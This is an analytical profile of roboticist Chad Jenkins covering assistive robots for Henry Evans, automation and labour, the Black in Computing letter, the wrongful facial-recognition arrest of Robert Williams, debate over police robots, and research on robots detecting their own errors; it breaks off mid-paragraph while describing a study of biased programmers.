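# Chad Jenkins on whom AI and robotics serve: policing, trustworthy systems and the accountability of researchers

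## Who is Chad Jenkins, and whom does he want robots to serve?

Odest Chadwicke (Chad) Jenkins is an American roboticist and a professor of robotics and of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan. His technical work is on robots that learn tasks from people. He also argues that a robot or an artificial intelligence (AI) system should be judged by who benefits from it and, in the words of the abstract in Robohub's *Chad Jenkins’ talk* (2021), who "will pay the cost" of its mistakes.

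Jenkins came to robotics through video games. In an interview with the researcher Jay Cunningham, Jenkins and Cunningham's *Understanding Robotics Research and Education* (2026), he traces his interest to an Atari console he got on Christmas Day 1981. He wanted to make games for it, studied computer graphics at Georgia Tech, and found that the mathematics behind virtual characters could also control real robots. He then earned a doctorate on humanoid robots at the University of Southern California and took a post at Brown University, where he was an associate professor by November 2013. That month, a post on the department's blog, Alden's *Chad Jenkins' TED talk* (2013), announced his best-known lecture. He moved to Michigan in 2015. From 2016 to 2023, he also edited a journal with Selma Šabanović, a human-robot interaction researcher at Indiana University, as he recalled in a public lecture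 there in October 2024. They wanted a more humane kind of peer review that considered a paper's wider effects as well as its results.

His main research field is learning from demonstration, which means teaching a robot a task by showing it how instead of writing code. For example, someone packs a bag of groceries in front of the robot's camera. Software then has to turn the camera data into a procedure the robot can carry out alone, with other groceries in another kitchen. Jenkins told Cunningham that the technical part is going well, and that the harder question is whether people will find such robots natural to work with.

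Jenkins has in mind mobile manipulators, robots that can move through human spaces and handle objects in them. A self-driving car can move through human spaces and a factory arm can handle objects, but doing both in an ordinary kitchen is still hard. For a long time it was also very expensive. The first robot Jenkins bought, at Brown in 2009, cost $400,000, more than his house. His first at Michigan cost $100,000, and by 2024 a small one sold for about $20,000.

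Some of the funding for Jenkins's career has come from the military. His honours include a Young Investigator Award from the US Office of Naval Research. In *Technology that serves all*, a University of Michigan interview from June 2020, he said that grants from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy build careers like his. In 2024 he said that most money for work like his will come from the Defense Department and corporations. He told a questioner that he had "no safeguards" against a dystopian outcome and could only choose good partners. He also said that future wars keep him up at night, because a government that risks machines instead of citizens loses one of its reasons for restraint.

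### Henry Evans

To show how a robot can serve someone, Jenkins talks about Henry Evans. In August 2002, when Evans was 40 and chief financial officer of a Silicon Valley company, the lining of an artery supplying his brain came loose and blocked the blood flow. He lost his speech and almost all movement below the neck, but his mind was intact and he could still feel touch, including itches he couldn't scratch. According to Stanford Magazine's *I Was Trapped in My Own Body* (2014), he was able to use a computer again with a tracker that moves the cursor when he moves his head slightly, and he clicks with the one finger he can use.

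Some years later Evans saw Charlie Kemp, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, on television with a PR2. The PR2 was a wheeled, human-sized robot with two arms, made by the Californian laboratory Willow Garage. Evans emailed Kemp and Steve Cousins of Willow Garage, and together they set out to make the PR2 a substitute for Evans's body. Kemp and Cousins first asked Evans and his wife Jane, who looks after him, which tasks would help most. Scratching and shaving ranked high. Evans also mocked up the screen he wanted, and Kemp's team worked from that.

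Jenkins had helped to develop software that lets a web browser on any computer exchange messages with a robot, which allowed Evans to operate the PR2 from home. Evans used it to scratch an itch on his face for the first time in ten years. To rehearse shaving, Evans, in California, steered an electric razor towards the face of Kemp, who sat still in Atlanta holding a kill switch, and not long afterwards Evans shaved himself.

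Then Evans wanted to fly. Jenkins bought a drone at a shopping mall in Palo Alto and wrote a simple web page that showed the view from its front camera, with buttons large enough for Evans to hit by pointing with his head. He took the drone to Evans's house, where Evans flew it over the garden, which his wheelchair could not enter, and up to the roof to look at solar panels he had never seen. Evans and Jenkins later gave a talk together, *Meet the robots for humanity* (2013), during which Evans flew a drone on a stage in Washington from his bed 3,000 miles away. TED's summary credits Jenkins's team with creating the drone, but Jenkins bought the one used in the garden and added the interface. Evans later told KALW (2015), a San Francisco radio station, that he felt amazement and freedom on his first outdoor flight before he crashed.

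On stage, Evans and Jenkins drew the lesson that one should first find out what a person needs, then find out what the technology can do, and bring the two together. Their own case supports this. Their drones cost about $300, and the one in the garden became valuable once someone had adapted it to the movements of one man's head and thumb. Introducing Jenkins's second lecture at Indiana University, Šabanović said that her students still begin her courses by watching the video.

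It is unclear how far this applies beyond Evans. He is a former executive who has a Stanford business degree, a devoted carer at home and friends in several robotics laboratories. *Immersive participatory design of assistive robots to support older adults*, which reports work with the couple on a later robot, says that the two "stand out distinctly beyond the average potential user".

Grice and Kemp (2019), in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, partly addressed the problem. They recruited 15 people with profound motor impairments who had never used the system, and had each control a PR2 robot in Atlanta over the web. On a standard clinical test of reaching and grasping, scored out of 57, the participants had a median of 3 with their own arms and averaged about 17 with the robot. Twelve of the 15 fetched a bottle and brought its straw to a mannequin's mouth, taking nearly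 half an hour on average. Participants were neutral about whether they would prefer the robot to a human carer.

Evans had a PR2 at home for seven days in the same research. After practice, he could feed himself about one spoonful of yogurt every five minutes. His best use of the robot was unplanned. He had it hold a hairbrush against his head and a towel by his mouth, and once lay comfortably for two and a half hours without calling anyone. Even so, Grice and Kemp judged the PR2 too fragile and too costly for consumers.

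A cheaper robot has since done well in the same house. In *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave Evans a head-worn sensor to drive a Stretch, a small mobile manipulator, for a week. He completed all 17 set tasks, 13 of them without a researcher having to reset something. The time he took to move a blanket, wipe his face and throw away the tissue fell by 47 per cent between the first day and the last. But muscle spasms sometimes moved the robot unintentionally, and Evans was already one of the most practised users of such machines anywhere. Padmanabha and colleagues call testing with more people crucial. Neither study tested the drone, so the only evidence of its benefit is Evans's own account and the footage.

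### Jobs and the comparison with slavery

Jenkins's list of good uses for robots has changed little. In 2013 he listed mobility for disabled people, care for older people, education, the environment and new kinds of middle-class jobs. In 2020 he named teaching more people, monitoring and repairing infrastructure, and making farms more productive. In 2024 he put care for ageing and disabled people first, adding that he would soon be one of them.

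He contrasts these with automation that merely makes an existing business more profitable. His usual example is driving, which he considers the most common kind of work. He asks where the drivers will go if machines drive the buses, taxis and lorries. VentureBeat, reporting on a panel in June 2020, recorded his fear that robotics will mostly make products cheaper and reduce the need for human labour. By 2024 he also worried that automation would concentrate power in a few people who no longer depend on the rest of society to get things done.

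This is in some tension with his own enthusiasms. Asked at Indiana where society most needs robots, he said that he would want as many as anyone could make, that he did not understand the need, and that the question was one for a labour economist. He expects humanoid robots to spread within five to twenty years, with materials handling among their first big jobs. People now earn wages moving boxes and stocking shelves. He also conceded that roboticists are building humanoids "without a particular need in mind", whereas with Evans the need had come first.

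In the Michigan interview of June 2020, Jenkins said that the American economy grew out of the unpaid and exploited work of Black people, and that engineers were now trying to build "an automated labor force that can be exploited the same way".

The comparison fails if taken literally. Slavery wronged the people who were enslaved, but nobody has shown that a warehouse robot can be wronged, and Jenkins does not suggest that it can. (Jasmine Lawrence of Alphabet's Everyday Robots project, not Jenkins, asked on the June panel whether robots are slaves or tools.) The harm to people is also different, because slaveholders forced people to work and kept what they produced, whereas an employer who automates may leave people with no work at all.

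The comparison is stronger as a claim about ownership. In both arrangements, the owner of the workforce collects its output and pays it no wage, and a family that starts without capital gets little of the proceeds. Jenkins's next sentence in the interview supports this reading, because he worries that the new technology will leave out people whom the country has historically disadvantaged. On this reading, robots have the economic role that enslaved workers had, and the descendants of those workers are among the people likely to be left out. The argument is serious, but it depends on who ends up owning the robots and how governments tax and share the gains, and Jenkins does not go into either.

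His language was milder by 2026. In Jenkins and Cunningham (2026), he called himself an "amateur labor economist" and said that robots will be good at some things and people at others, and that "we want to find the right balance", raising productivity and the quality of life together. He did not mention race or exploitation. In 2020 he had been speaking within weeks of George Floyd's murder, to an interviewer who had asked about inclusion. He has not retracted the earlier remark, and the questions about displaced drivers and concentrated power date from late 2024. But the balance he described in 2026 concerns which tasks people and robots do. Society could get that balance exactly right and still send nearly all the income to the owners of the machines, which was the worry in 2020.

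### The Black in Computing letter

The Michigan interview took place because Jenkins had just helped start a public campaign. Black in Computing's *An Open Letter & Call to Action to the Computing Community* appeared on 8 June 2020, two weeks after Floyd's death. Quincy Brown, Tyrone Grandison, Jamika Burge, Tawanna Dillahunt and Jenkins, all Black computing professionals with doctorates, initiated it.

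Much of the letter is testimony about Black students harassed in computer laboratories by people who thought they did not belong there, and about lone Black professors who lose research time because every diversity task falls to them. The signatories also reject the idea that computing is neutral. They say that AI and big data target people who were already disadvantaged, that machine learning systems "routinely identify Black people as animals and criminals", and that others use algorithms to build segregation into housing, lending, admissions and hiring. The letter itself cites no studies to support these claims or show how common such failures are. Its demands include workplaces free of racism, compliance with existing civil rights law by every organisation that takes public money, and review bodies that would collect data on whether outcomes are fair.

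Speaking for himself, Jenkins went further than his co-signatories. He told the Michigan interviewer that the 2016 election result came from a lack of diversity in computing, because a more diverse staff at Facebook would have stopped the consultancy Cambridge Analytica from misusing its data. He acknowledged that this might sound drastic, and he gave no evidence for it. On the June panel he observed that computing power and imprisonment had both grown exponentially since 1965, and said he feared AI was building a "future Jim Crow", after the laws that once enforced segregation in the American South. The growth of both does not show that one caused the other, and he offered the remark as a worry about the future.

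Later in June VentureBeat counted more than 100 Black signatories besides Jenkins and more than 100 allies. In July the Computing Research Association, an American body, reprinted the demands in CRA's *Amplifying Resources for Inclusiveness in Computing* and urged its members to act. The number of signatures eventually passed 700. According to a note under the letter, some people who shared its concerns did not sign because they feared the consequences.

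The initiators were soon disappointed. In *Reflections on Black in Computing*, published in the April issue of *Communications of the ACM*, Brown, Grandison and colleagues (2021) found "little real action beyond initial statements". They also changed some of the letter's wording. The letter had blamed machine learning systems for labelling Black people as criminals, but in the article they correct this mid-sentence and blame "those who are developing the algorithms". They also added a passage telling corporations that publishing diversity figures has not improved Black employees' lives.

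Ten months is a short time to change hiring or admissions, and the five gave no count of what institutions had or had not done. Jenkins has since given rough figures for one programme, computer science at his own university. In 2020, 39 of its more than 2,500 majors were Black. In October 2024 he put the number at about 50 of more than 3,300, so the share had stayed at roughly 1.5 per cent.

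## What does he say about police use of AI and robots?

Jenkins's main statement on the harm AI can do is a talk called "That Ain't Right: AI Mistakes and Black Lives". His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) shows that he gave it nine times, from a Black in Computing webinar in July 2020 to a Black in AI meeting in New Orleans in November 2022. In the abstract at Robohub, he asks who bears the consequences of the "likely mistakes and potential misuse" of AI systems. He repeated the question word for word in *Equity & Justice in Computing*, the version he gave at the University of Illinois in September 2021.

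A system makes a mistake when its output is wrong, whereas people misuse a system when they use its output, right or wrong, for a purpose it should not serve. The abstract does not mention the police and soon moves on to research funding. According to an undated summary of a recorded version, the University of Bremen's *That ain't right*, he attacks the common belief that a computer's decisions are automatically unbiased. The link with policing comes mostly from one man's case.

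### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a security camera filmed a man stealing five watches from a shop in downtown Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the footage through facial recognition software, which compares a face with stored photographs to find possible matches. The software returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a Detroit suburb. The report sent to the Detroit police included a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

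A detective then arranged for a security contractor to view the photograph in a line-up of six. She had watched the footage but had not been in the shop, and she picked Robert Williams. The police arrested him on that evidence outside his house in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show them it was someone else. Even so, they released him only on bond, and prosecutors dropped the case two weeks later.

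He sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed by a photo line-up. They may hold such a line-up only if independent evidence already ties the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and to review every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The agreement applies only to Detroit, and a federal court can enforce it for four years, until 2028. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, three of them in Detroit.

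Robert Williams was arrested while his children watched, and he spent a night in a cell. He sued the city of Detroit, its police chief and the detective, and the city's taxpayers bore the cost. The companies that made the software were not defendants and paid nothing.

Jenkins did think that the people who build such systems owed Robert Williams something. In November 2020, the journalist David Berreby reported in the New York Times article *Can We Make Our Robots Less Biased Than We Are?* that Jenkins had framed a conference talk that year as an apology to Williams. The talk was probably an early version of "That Ain't Right". Jenkins's CV lists one 2020 conference talk under that title, at the TransAIR Conference on 28 September, and his other conference keynotes that year had a title about robot software. This match is an inference, because the CV records only titles and dates.

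Jenkins was apologising as a member of his profession. He does not work on facial recognition himself, though he told the University of Michigan in June 2020 that some of his colleagues do. He works in a related field, computer vision, and his older papers include methods for tracking people on video and recognising what they are doing. The apology fits the Black in Computing letter he helped to write that June, whose signatories hold that racism is "also rooted in our discipline".

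A collective apology like this one is open to objection because Jenkins had not written the software, bought it or made the arrest, and because apologizing for a whole profession can make the detective who ignored a printed warning look like a minor figure. But nobody from the companies had to answer for anything in court, and an apology from a researcher at least acknowledges that the people who build the technology share responsibility.

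What would have prevented the arrest is a harder matter. In the Michigan interview Jenkins said that facial recognition systems are often biased against people with darker skin, and that a workforce which truly represented society would produce better and "potentially fairer" ones. Official tests support him on the bias. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which evaluates such software for the US government, reported that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing two photographs. (The police had searched a whole database for Robert Williams, where the differences were less uniform, and one bad match cannot show that race caused it.)

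But Jenkins's remedy deals with the software's mistake, and Detroit's new rules deal almost entirely with its misuse. A more accurate program would have spared Robert Williams, but it would not help someone whom the police identify correctly and should have left alone. *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (Currier, 2020) reprints a passage in which Williams wrote that he did not want officers at his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them at a protest the government disliked. More accurate software would make it easier for the police to find protesters this way. Jenkins partly recognised the problem when he told the Michigan interviewer that facial recognition is used "to do things it probably shouldn't be doing", but he did not say which things, or whether the police should have it at all.

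### The "future Jim Crow"

On the June 2020 panel, Jenkins said he feared a "future Jim Crow", meaning a racial caste system rebuilt with AI. According to VentureBeat, he took the idea from *The New Jim Crow* by the legal scholar Michelle Alexander.

Alexander argues that criminal records came to exclude Black people much as segregation laws once had, but without any mention of race. Federal grants rewarded police departments for drug arrests, and the law let officers stop almost anyone on suspicion of drugs, so police filled the prisons disproportionately with Black men. Once people were released, their criminal records barred them from many jobs, from public housing and, in many places, from voting.

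Jenkins did not explain how AI would extend this, but his other remarks suggest an answer. In the Michigan interview he described data used "to build profiles that increasingly drive our world", and listed policing alongside mortgages, admissions and hiring. Such a profile could follow a person from one decision to the next, much as a conviction does now. It could also affect people who have never been convicted. This danger is plausible whatever the size of the prison population.

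Jenkins did, however, compare the exponential growth of computing since 1965 with that of the prison population. The Voting Rights Act and Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling, both date from that year.

For much of the period he was roughly right. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US government's source for these figures, counted about 211,000 people in state and federal prisons in 1965 and 196,000 in 1972. By the end of 2009 there were 1.6 million. That eightfold rise since 1972 is exponential growth in the ordinary sense, at close to 6 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 12 years. Growth in computing is much faster, since a quantity that doubles every two years grows more than 300,000-fold in 37 years.

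The comparison does not hold after 2009, because the number of prisoners fell while computing power kept growing. The number of prisoners had been falling for a decade when Jenkins spoke, and by the end of 2020 it was about 1.2 million, a quarter below the peak. The pandemic caused part of that last drop, and the number had risen to about 1.25 million by the end of 2023.

The timing poses another problem for Jenkins's argument, because prisons filled up in the 1980s and 1990s, before police had modern facial recognition or machine learning, and emptied somewhat as those tools spread. The causes Alexander describes, such as drug laws, sentencing and police funding, don't depend on computers. The joint rise of chips and prisons since 1965 is therefore not evidence for his worry about the future, and he could drop it without weakening his case. The worry may still be justified, since a system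 can exclude people from work and credit without imprisoning them. The racial gap also persisted after prison numbers fell, and in 2019 the states and the federal government still imprisoned Black residents at about five times the rate of white residents.

### The pledge against police robots

Jenkins's only recorded remarks on police use of robots, as opposed to software, are a short passage in Berreby's article about a pledge he did not sign.

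The background to the pledge includes the police killing of Micah Johnson in Dallas in July 2016. Johnson had shot dead five officers. After negotiations failed, police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him by remote control and set them off. He was the first person American police had killed with a robot. No AI was involved, and officers made every decision. Some roboticists were troubled that police had used a machine built to protect people from bombs to deliver one. In 2018, police in Maine used a robot in a similar way against the home of a mentally ill man.

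In *No Justice, No Robots* (June 2020), Williams, Haring and colleagues promised not to take part in robotics or AI research with state and local police or with the federal immigration and border agencies. They also promised to refuse funding for technology meant for those agencies and to press their universities to cut ties with brutal or prejudiced forces. About 110 people signed, around half of them doctoral students, including two at Michigan. Andra Keay, who chaired the panel on which Jenkins spoke that month, also signed.

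Their text is milder than its title. The signatories accept that "excellent researchers" do valuable work with the police and that some departments have not been brutal. They want laws requiring public consent before a police force acquires a robot, and proper training if it acquires one anyway. They say they refuse because they cannot trust their local forces not to misuse the machines.

Tom Williams, a roboticist at the Colorado School of Mines and the first name on the list, went further on the June panel. He argued that researchers should refuse to build even harmless or useful robots for the police, because collaborating "launders the reputation" of policing and condones what the police do. On this view, even a safe bomb-disposal robot is objectionable, because the public would take it as a sign that respectable scientists consider the police a suitable partner.

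Williams and Haring (2023) developed this into a full argument in a paper also called *No Justice, No Robots*. They start from the philosopher David Danks's definition of trust as making yourself vulnerable to someone because you have good reason to think they are suitably disposed. A roboticist who works with a police lieutenant is vulnerable because he may misuse the robot, her name may lend respectability to a bad actor, and students from communities that the police have mistreated may decide not to join her lab. She also has to consider whether to trust his department and American policing as a whole, because a decent officer can work in a bad department, and a decent department can belong to a bad institution.

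They argue that policing fails as an institution. They trace Southern policing to slave patrols, draw on Alexander's account of the drug war, and cite data from the campaign group Campaign Zero showing that Los Angeles police upheld 5 per cent of civilian complaints, 1 per cent of those about force and none about discrimination. They argue that reform leaves the police in charge of their own accountability, and conclude that roboticists should refuse all collaboration and work for the abolition of the police. They say the signatories of the 2020 pledge do not necessarily share this position.

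The argument has gaps. An institution's origins are weak evidence about its present conduct, and Williams and Haring connect the two by claiming that nothing shows its dispositions have fundamentally changed, which puts the burden of proof on the other side. They also allow a researcher to treat missing police data as a sign of bad character. That may be fair to a secretive department, but it means a department can offer only good figures or no figures, and they advise suspicion of the good figures too. Their main example of reputation laundering is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's dealings with the financier Jeffrey Epstein, which shows that a disgraced man can benefit from a university's name. They assert that a robotics project makes people think better of a police force, but they do not measure this effect.

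They may overrate roboticists' power as well. They write that robots are specialised machines, so police will struggle to get useful ones without researchers' help. Yet by their own figures, the Pentagon had passed some 700 surplus robots to police forces by 2016. Manufacturers are also willing to supply police. When Boston Dynamics and five other companies promised in 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots, they added that they did not object to existing technologies governments use to "defend themselves and uphold their laws" (Fortune, 2022). By November 2025, according to company figures given to Bloomberg, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in armed stand-offs, hostage rescues and chemical spills. A boycott by academics has not kept robots from the police, though it could still matter for machines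 not yet designed.

### Does representation answer the pledge?

Jenkins told Berreby that the pledge was worth considering, but he declined to sign it because he thought the bigger issue was who is in the laboratories and boardrooms where people decide what to build.

He did not oppose boycotts as such. In his notes for the June panel, printed in Robohub's *Conversation on racism and robotics* (2020), he suggested that universities might refuse leave to staff who wanted to work at companies with poor records on equal opportunity, and he named OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In a rather sympathetic aside about the police in the same notes, he wrote that professors, "like law enforcement", are "asked to do too much". Someone who thinks the police are overloaded will want to change their job, whereas Tom Williams thinks the institution should not exist in its present form.

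Jenkins's career also suggests that he does not favour refusal. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded his early work on "Tactical Teams", a project about robots and people manoeuvring together. Since 2020 he has been a trustee of CNA, a non-profit research organisation known for its naval analysis, which also advises police departments. Nothing suggests that he has been involved in its police work, or that the post affected his view of the pledge.

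Two other roboticists in Berreby's article argued more directly for engagement, and neither is a signatory. One is Cindy Bethel of Mississippi State University, who has worked with the police for years. Her research includes a display for bomb-disposal robots and an experiment in which human interviewers misled eyewitnesses but robot interviewers did not. The experiment is a good test of the pledge because a tool that avoids distorting witnesses' memories could prevent some wrongful arrests. Robert Williams went to jail partly because a detective took a weak identification for a strong one. Tom Williams and Kerstin Haring accept that such projects are useful but want researchers to pursue them with social workers instead. That would require shrinking or abolishing police forces first, as they admit, so it would not help witnesses whom the police interview in the meantime.

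Ayanna Howard, then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that researchers with doubts about police robots should keep advising the police, because somebody will, and if they quit, only people without doubts will be left to do it. But the same argument could justify continuing to advise almost anyone. It is weak without some account of what the critic has changed by staying and when she would leave.

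Jenkins's answer differs from both because it concerns who builds the technology and leaves open whom they build it for. It partly addresses the fear of misuse. The Computing Research Association's *CCC Council Member Chad Jenkins in NYT Article* (2021) notes that the experiences in the Black in Computing letter include being stopped by campus police. A Black engineer who has been through that may foresee abuses that her colleagues miss, and in a boardroom she might be able to stop a sale. But she may still lack the power to prevent abuse once the police own the machine. Changing who worked at a robotics company would not have stopped officers in Dallas from taping explosives to a robot they already had.

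Making laboratories more representative does not answer Tom Williams's objection that working with the police lends them respectability. If it does lend them respectability, a laboratory that looks like America lends at least as much as one that does not, and possibly more. To reject the objection, Jenkins would have to say either that the effect is small or that the police deserve some respectability. He has said neither, though both positions are defensible.

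Williams and Haring argue that collaboration drives away the students Jenkins most wants to recruit, so anyone who cares about representation has a reason to sign. They offer no survey or enrolment figures for this, and it may be false, since some of those students will have relatives in the police or want safer policing where they live. Someone could find out by asking the students. Until then, "representation is the bigger issue" is not by itself a reason to decline.

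He could have drawn a better reply from his own work. The robotics degree he designed at Michigan has second-year students talk both to the people who will use a machine and to the people it will affect, as he told Jenkins and Cunningham in 2026. Henry Evans was both, but with a police robot the user is an officer and the person affected is whoever is on the other side of the door, who has no say in the design and may not have done anything wrong. The pledge's call for public consent before a police force buys a robot would give such people a voice, and Jenkins could support it without refusing to work with the police.

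## What does he think makes an AI system or robot trustworthy?

In his talks, essays and papers, Jenkins repeatedly gives one technical and one social condition for trusting an AI system. People must be able to tell when the system is wrong, and the teams that build it should resemble the people it affects.

### Telling when the system is wrong

In the 2026 interview (Jenkins and Cunningham), Jenkins said the biggest issue with modern AI is not knowing "when the AI is right or when it's wrong". He said it is right most of the time but can also give a wrong answer with high confidence.

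If someone uses AI to write a letter, he said, the repercussions of an error are small. A robot may have a lot of force and work near people, so a similar error can injure someone. He did not mention that the letter's author can also catch errors by reading the draft before sending it. If a robot arm mistakes a hand for a cup, nobody can catch the error unless the system signals doubt before the arm moves.

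In *DNBP*, a 2023 paper from Jenkins's laboratory, Opipari, Pavlasek and colleagues ask how useful a neural network with 99 per cent accuracy is "if we do not know the 1% of time it is wrong". Suppose a robot picks up 1,000 objects a day and gets ten wrong. If it flags those ten, a person can check them in minutes; otherwise, someone has to check all 1,000 or accept ten errors a day.

Opipari and colleagues use the arrest of Robert Williams to show the harm such errors cause. It is an awkward example because a warning helps only if the person who gets it has a reason to act on it, and the Detroit police arrested Williams despite the warning that came with the match.

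### Generative inference

Jenkins favours generative inference, which estimates the state of the world by testing how well each hypothesis would explain the sensor data. Many neural networks for vision instead go straight from image to answer, and the reasons for that answer are hard to recover from the network's internal numbers.

Mobile robots have long used generative inference to work out where they are. The software keeps a list of possible locations, predicts what the sensors should record at each, and gives more weight to those whose predictions match the actual readings. If the sensors detect a wall where the favoured location should have a corridor, the software shifts weight to other locations. An engineer can see afterwards which hypothesis failed and why.

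Here is an invented example. A robot is looking for a mug. From the colour image, a detector gives a probability of 0.9 that the mug is on the left of the table and 0.1 that it is on the right. The robot also has a depth image, which records how far away each surface is. If the mug were on the left, a depth image like this one would have a likelihood of 0.02. If it were on the right, the likelihood would be 0.6. The software multiplies each probability by its likelihood:

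- left: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- right: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

It then divides each result by their sum, 0.078, so that the two probabilities add up to one. The probability of "left" falls from 0.9 to about 0.23. The detector was probably wrong, because the depth image doesn't look like a scene with a mug on the left. But the probability of "right" is only about 0.77, so the robot might still do well to look again before reaching.

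*GRIP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a more elaborate system built on this principle, for a robot that has to find household objects in bad light or clutter. A neural network marks boxes in the colour image where the object might be and gives each a score. The system keeps even the low-scoring boxes, because it couldn't recover the right box after discarding it. It then makes 625 guesses at the object's position and angle, with more of them in the high-scoring boxes. For each guess, graphics software draws the depth image that the camera would record if the guess were correct. The system compares this with the real depth image, drops poor guesses, makes new ones near the good ones, and repeats. The guesses usually settle in under ten seconds.

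They compared GRIP with PoseCNN, a neural network from 2017, on 15 objects, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives no credit for errors above 4 centimetres. In ordinary light GRIP scored 0.61 and PoseCNN 0.43. In darkness or under a single lamp the scores were 0.53 and 0.41, and in clutter 0.50 and 0.36. One of GRIP's failures was a real mug, on which it scored 0.22 in ordinary light, against 0.35 for PoseCNN, because thin parts such as handles leave few points in a depth image, and the handle shows which way a mug is facing.

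The method can only compare the hypotheses it has. Suppose the mug in this invented example is really on a shelf behind the robot. The depth image fits both hypotheses badly, with a likelihood of 0.001 for "left" and 0.0001 for "right". The same arithmetic still gives "left" a probability of 99 per cent, because the two probabilities have to add up to one. Jenkins complains about this kind of confident error. A designer can guard against it, but only by deliberately adding a check, such as an alarm that goes off whenever even the best hypothesis fits badly.

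A wrong hypothesis can also fit the evidence well. In one cluttered scene, GRIP misidentified a large clamp as an extra-large one, which has the same shape and is only slightly bigger. GRIP also needs a 3D model of every object and assumes that there is only one of each, conditions that would be hard to meet in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Opipari and colleagues built DNBP, which learns its rules for scoring hypotheses from examples. In earlier systems of this type, engineers had to write those rules by hand, and the rules suited only one kind of object. DNBP tracks things with joints, such as hands, by a method called nonparametric belief propagation. It keeps many guesses for each joint and uses the guesses for one joint to narrow down those for the next, since a fingertip can't be far from its knuckle. In one test, the researchers placed a block over part of a simulated pendulum. The guesses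 spread out in the frames where the block hid more than a quarter of the pendulum and stayed close together in the rest. DNBP was about as accurate as an ordinary neural network at tracking the pendulum's moving parts, and its advantage was that the spread of its guesses gave a warning when too much of the pendulum was hidden.

That test was easy, because a block in front of the camera is an obvious reason for doubt. The warning matters most when the view is clear but the estimate is still wrong. Neural networks now score the hypotheses, which brings back some of the opacity, because an engineer can see which hypotheses scored well but not why.

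### Can learned robots detect their own failures?

In an August 2020 essay for VentureBeat, Jenkins wrote that it would be more fun to argue that nonparametric belief propagation "will become a better option than neural networks" for robots. Robotics has since moved towards neural networks. Zollo and Zemel (2025) write in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* that the field has embraced large models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements.

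Zollo and Zemel asked whether the confidence of such models matches their record. If a model reports 80 per cent confidence on a set of attempts, it should succeed on 80 per cent of them. They tested four models on simulated household tasks and measured each model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen movements. This figure matched the results best about halfway through a task and usually became less accurate towards the end. It may stay high after a failure that the robot can't undo, because it reflects only the next movement, not whether the task can still succeed.

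They also sketched a safeguard, using the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. The robot would stop if its confidence was unusually low for that stage of the task and its gripper was close to an object. In one run, this might have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted an attempt that succeeded.

Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tried to improve the confidence figure itself. Godwin measured how reliably the figure ranked failed attempts as riskier than successful ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The original model scored 0.45. After training on examples of success and failure, it scored 0.73 but completed an average of 55 out of 100 simulated tasks, down from 58. A small separate detector, which left the original model unchanged, scored 0.64. The test was too small to show that retraining worked better than adding the detector.

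Others also leave the robot's controller alone and add a second program to monitor it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one such monitor, Sentinel, which checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent and uses a model that can answer questions about video to judge whether the task is progressing. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) observe that general-purpose robot controllers "remain brittle during execution". Their monitor predicts the result of a proposed movement and estimates the risk before the robot makes it. They report that it balanced accuracy with early warning, both in simulation and on real robots.

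This research supports Jenkins's account of the problem better than his solution. A learned robot's own confidence is a poor guide to failure, but engineers are making it more reliable without going back to generative inference. With this approach, they lose some of the ability to see why the system was wrong. A person can compare the depth images that GRIP generates with the real one, whereas ReAP makes its predictions in a code that its network has learned.

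A success rate does not show whether a robot can detect its own failures. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented Google DeepMind's latest robot model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with 96 per cent success. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company had not disclosed how many attempts the robot made or how long they took.

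At that rate, four attempts in every hundred fail. When one fails, the robot may stop and signal for help, or it may put a bracket in the wrong place and carry on. For a worker further down the line, that difference could matter more than another percentage point of success. If a robot reported 96 per cent confidence on every attempt, its confidence would match its overall success rate but wouldn't show which attempts had failed.

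### Should the builders resemble the people affected?

Jenkins's social condition is also meant to catch errors, through the people who build AI. In the VentureBeat essay he wrote that they should "reflect society". He said OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Clearview and Amazon were far from doing so, and presented the arrest of Robert Williams as a result. But none of the four supplied the software in that case, so the arrest is not evidence about their staff.

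More diverse teams could make a system better by noticing failures that other teams miss, choosing better data, or objecting to projects that nobody should build, but each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, began testing commercial face-analysis software after she noticed that a program failed to detect her face. Opipari and colleagues cite her work with Timnit Gebru among the research that predicted mistakes like the one in Detroit. But her case alone can't show that diverse teams generally write less biased software.

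Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested this in a field experiment with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's maths scores from the kind of details in a job application, and apply it to 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. To test for bias, the researchers also included pairs of applicants who were identical except for their gender.

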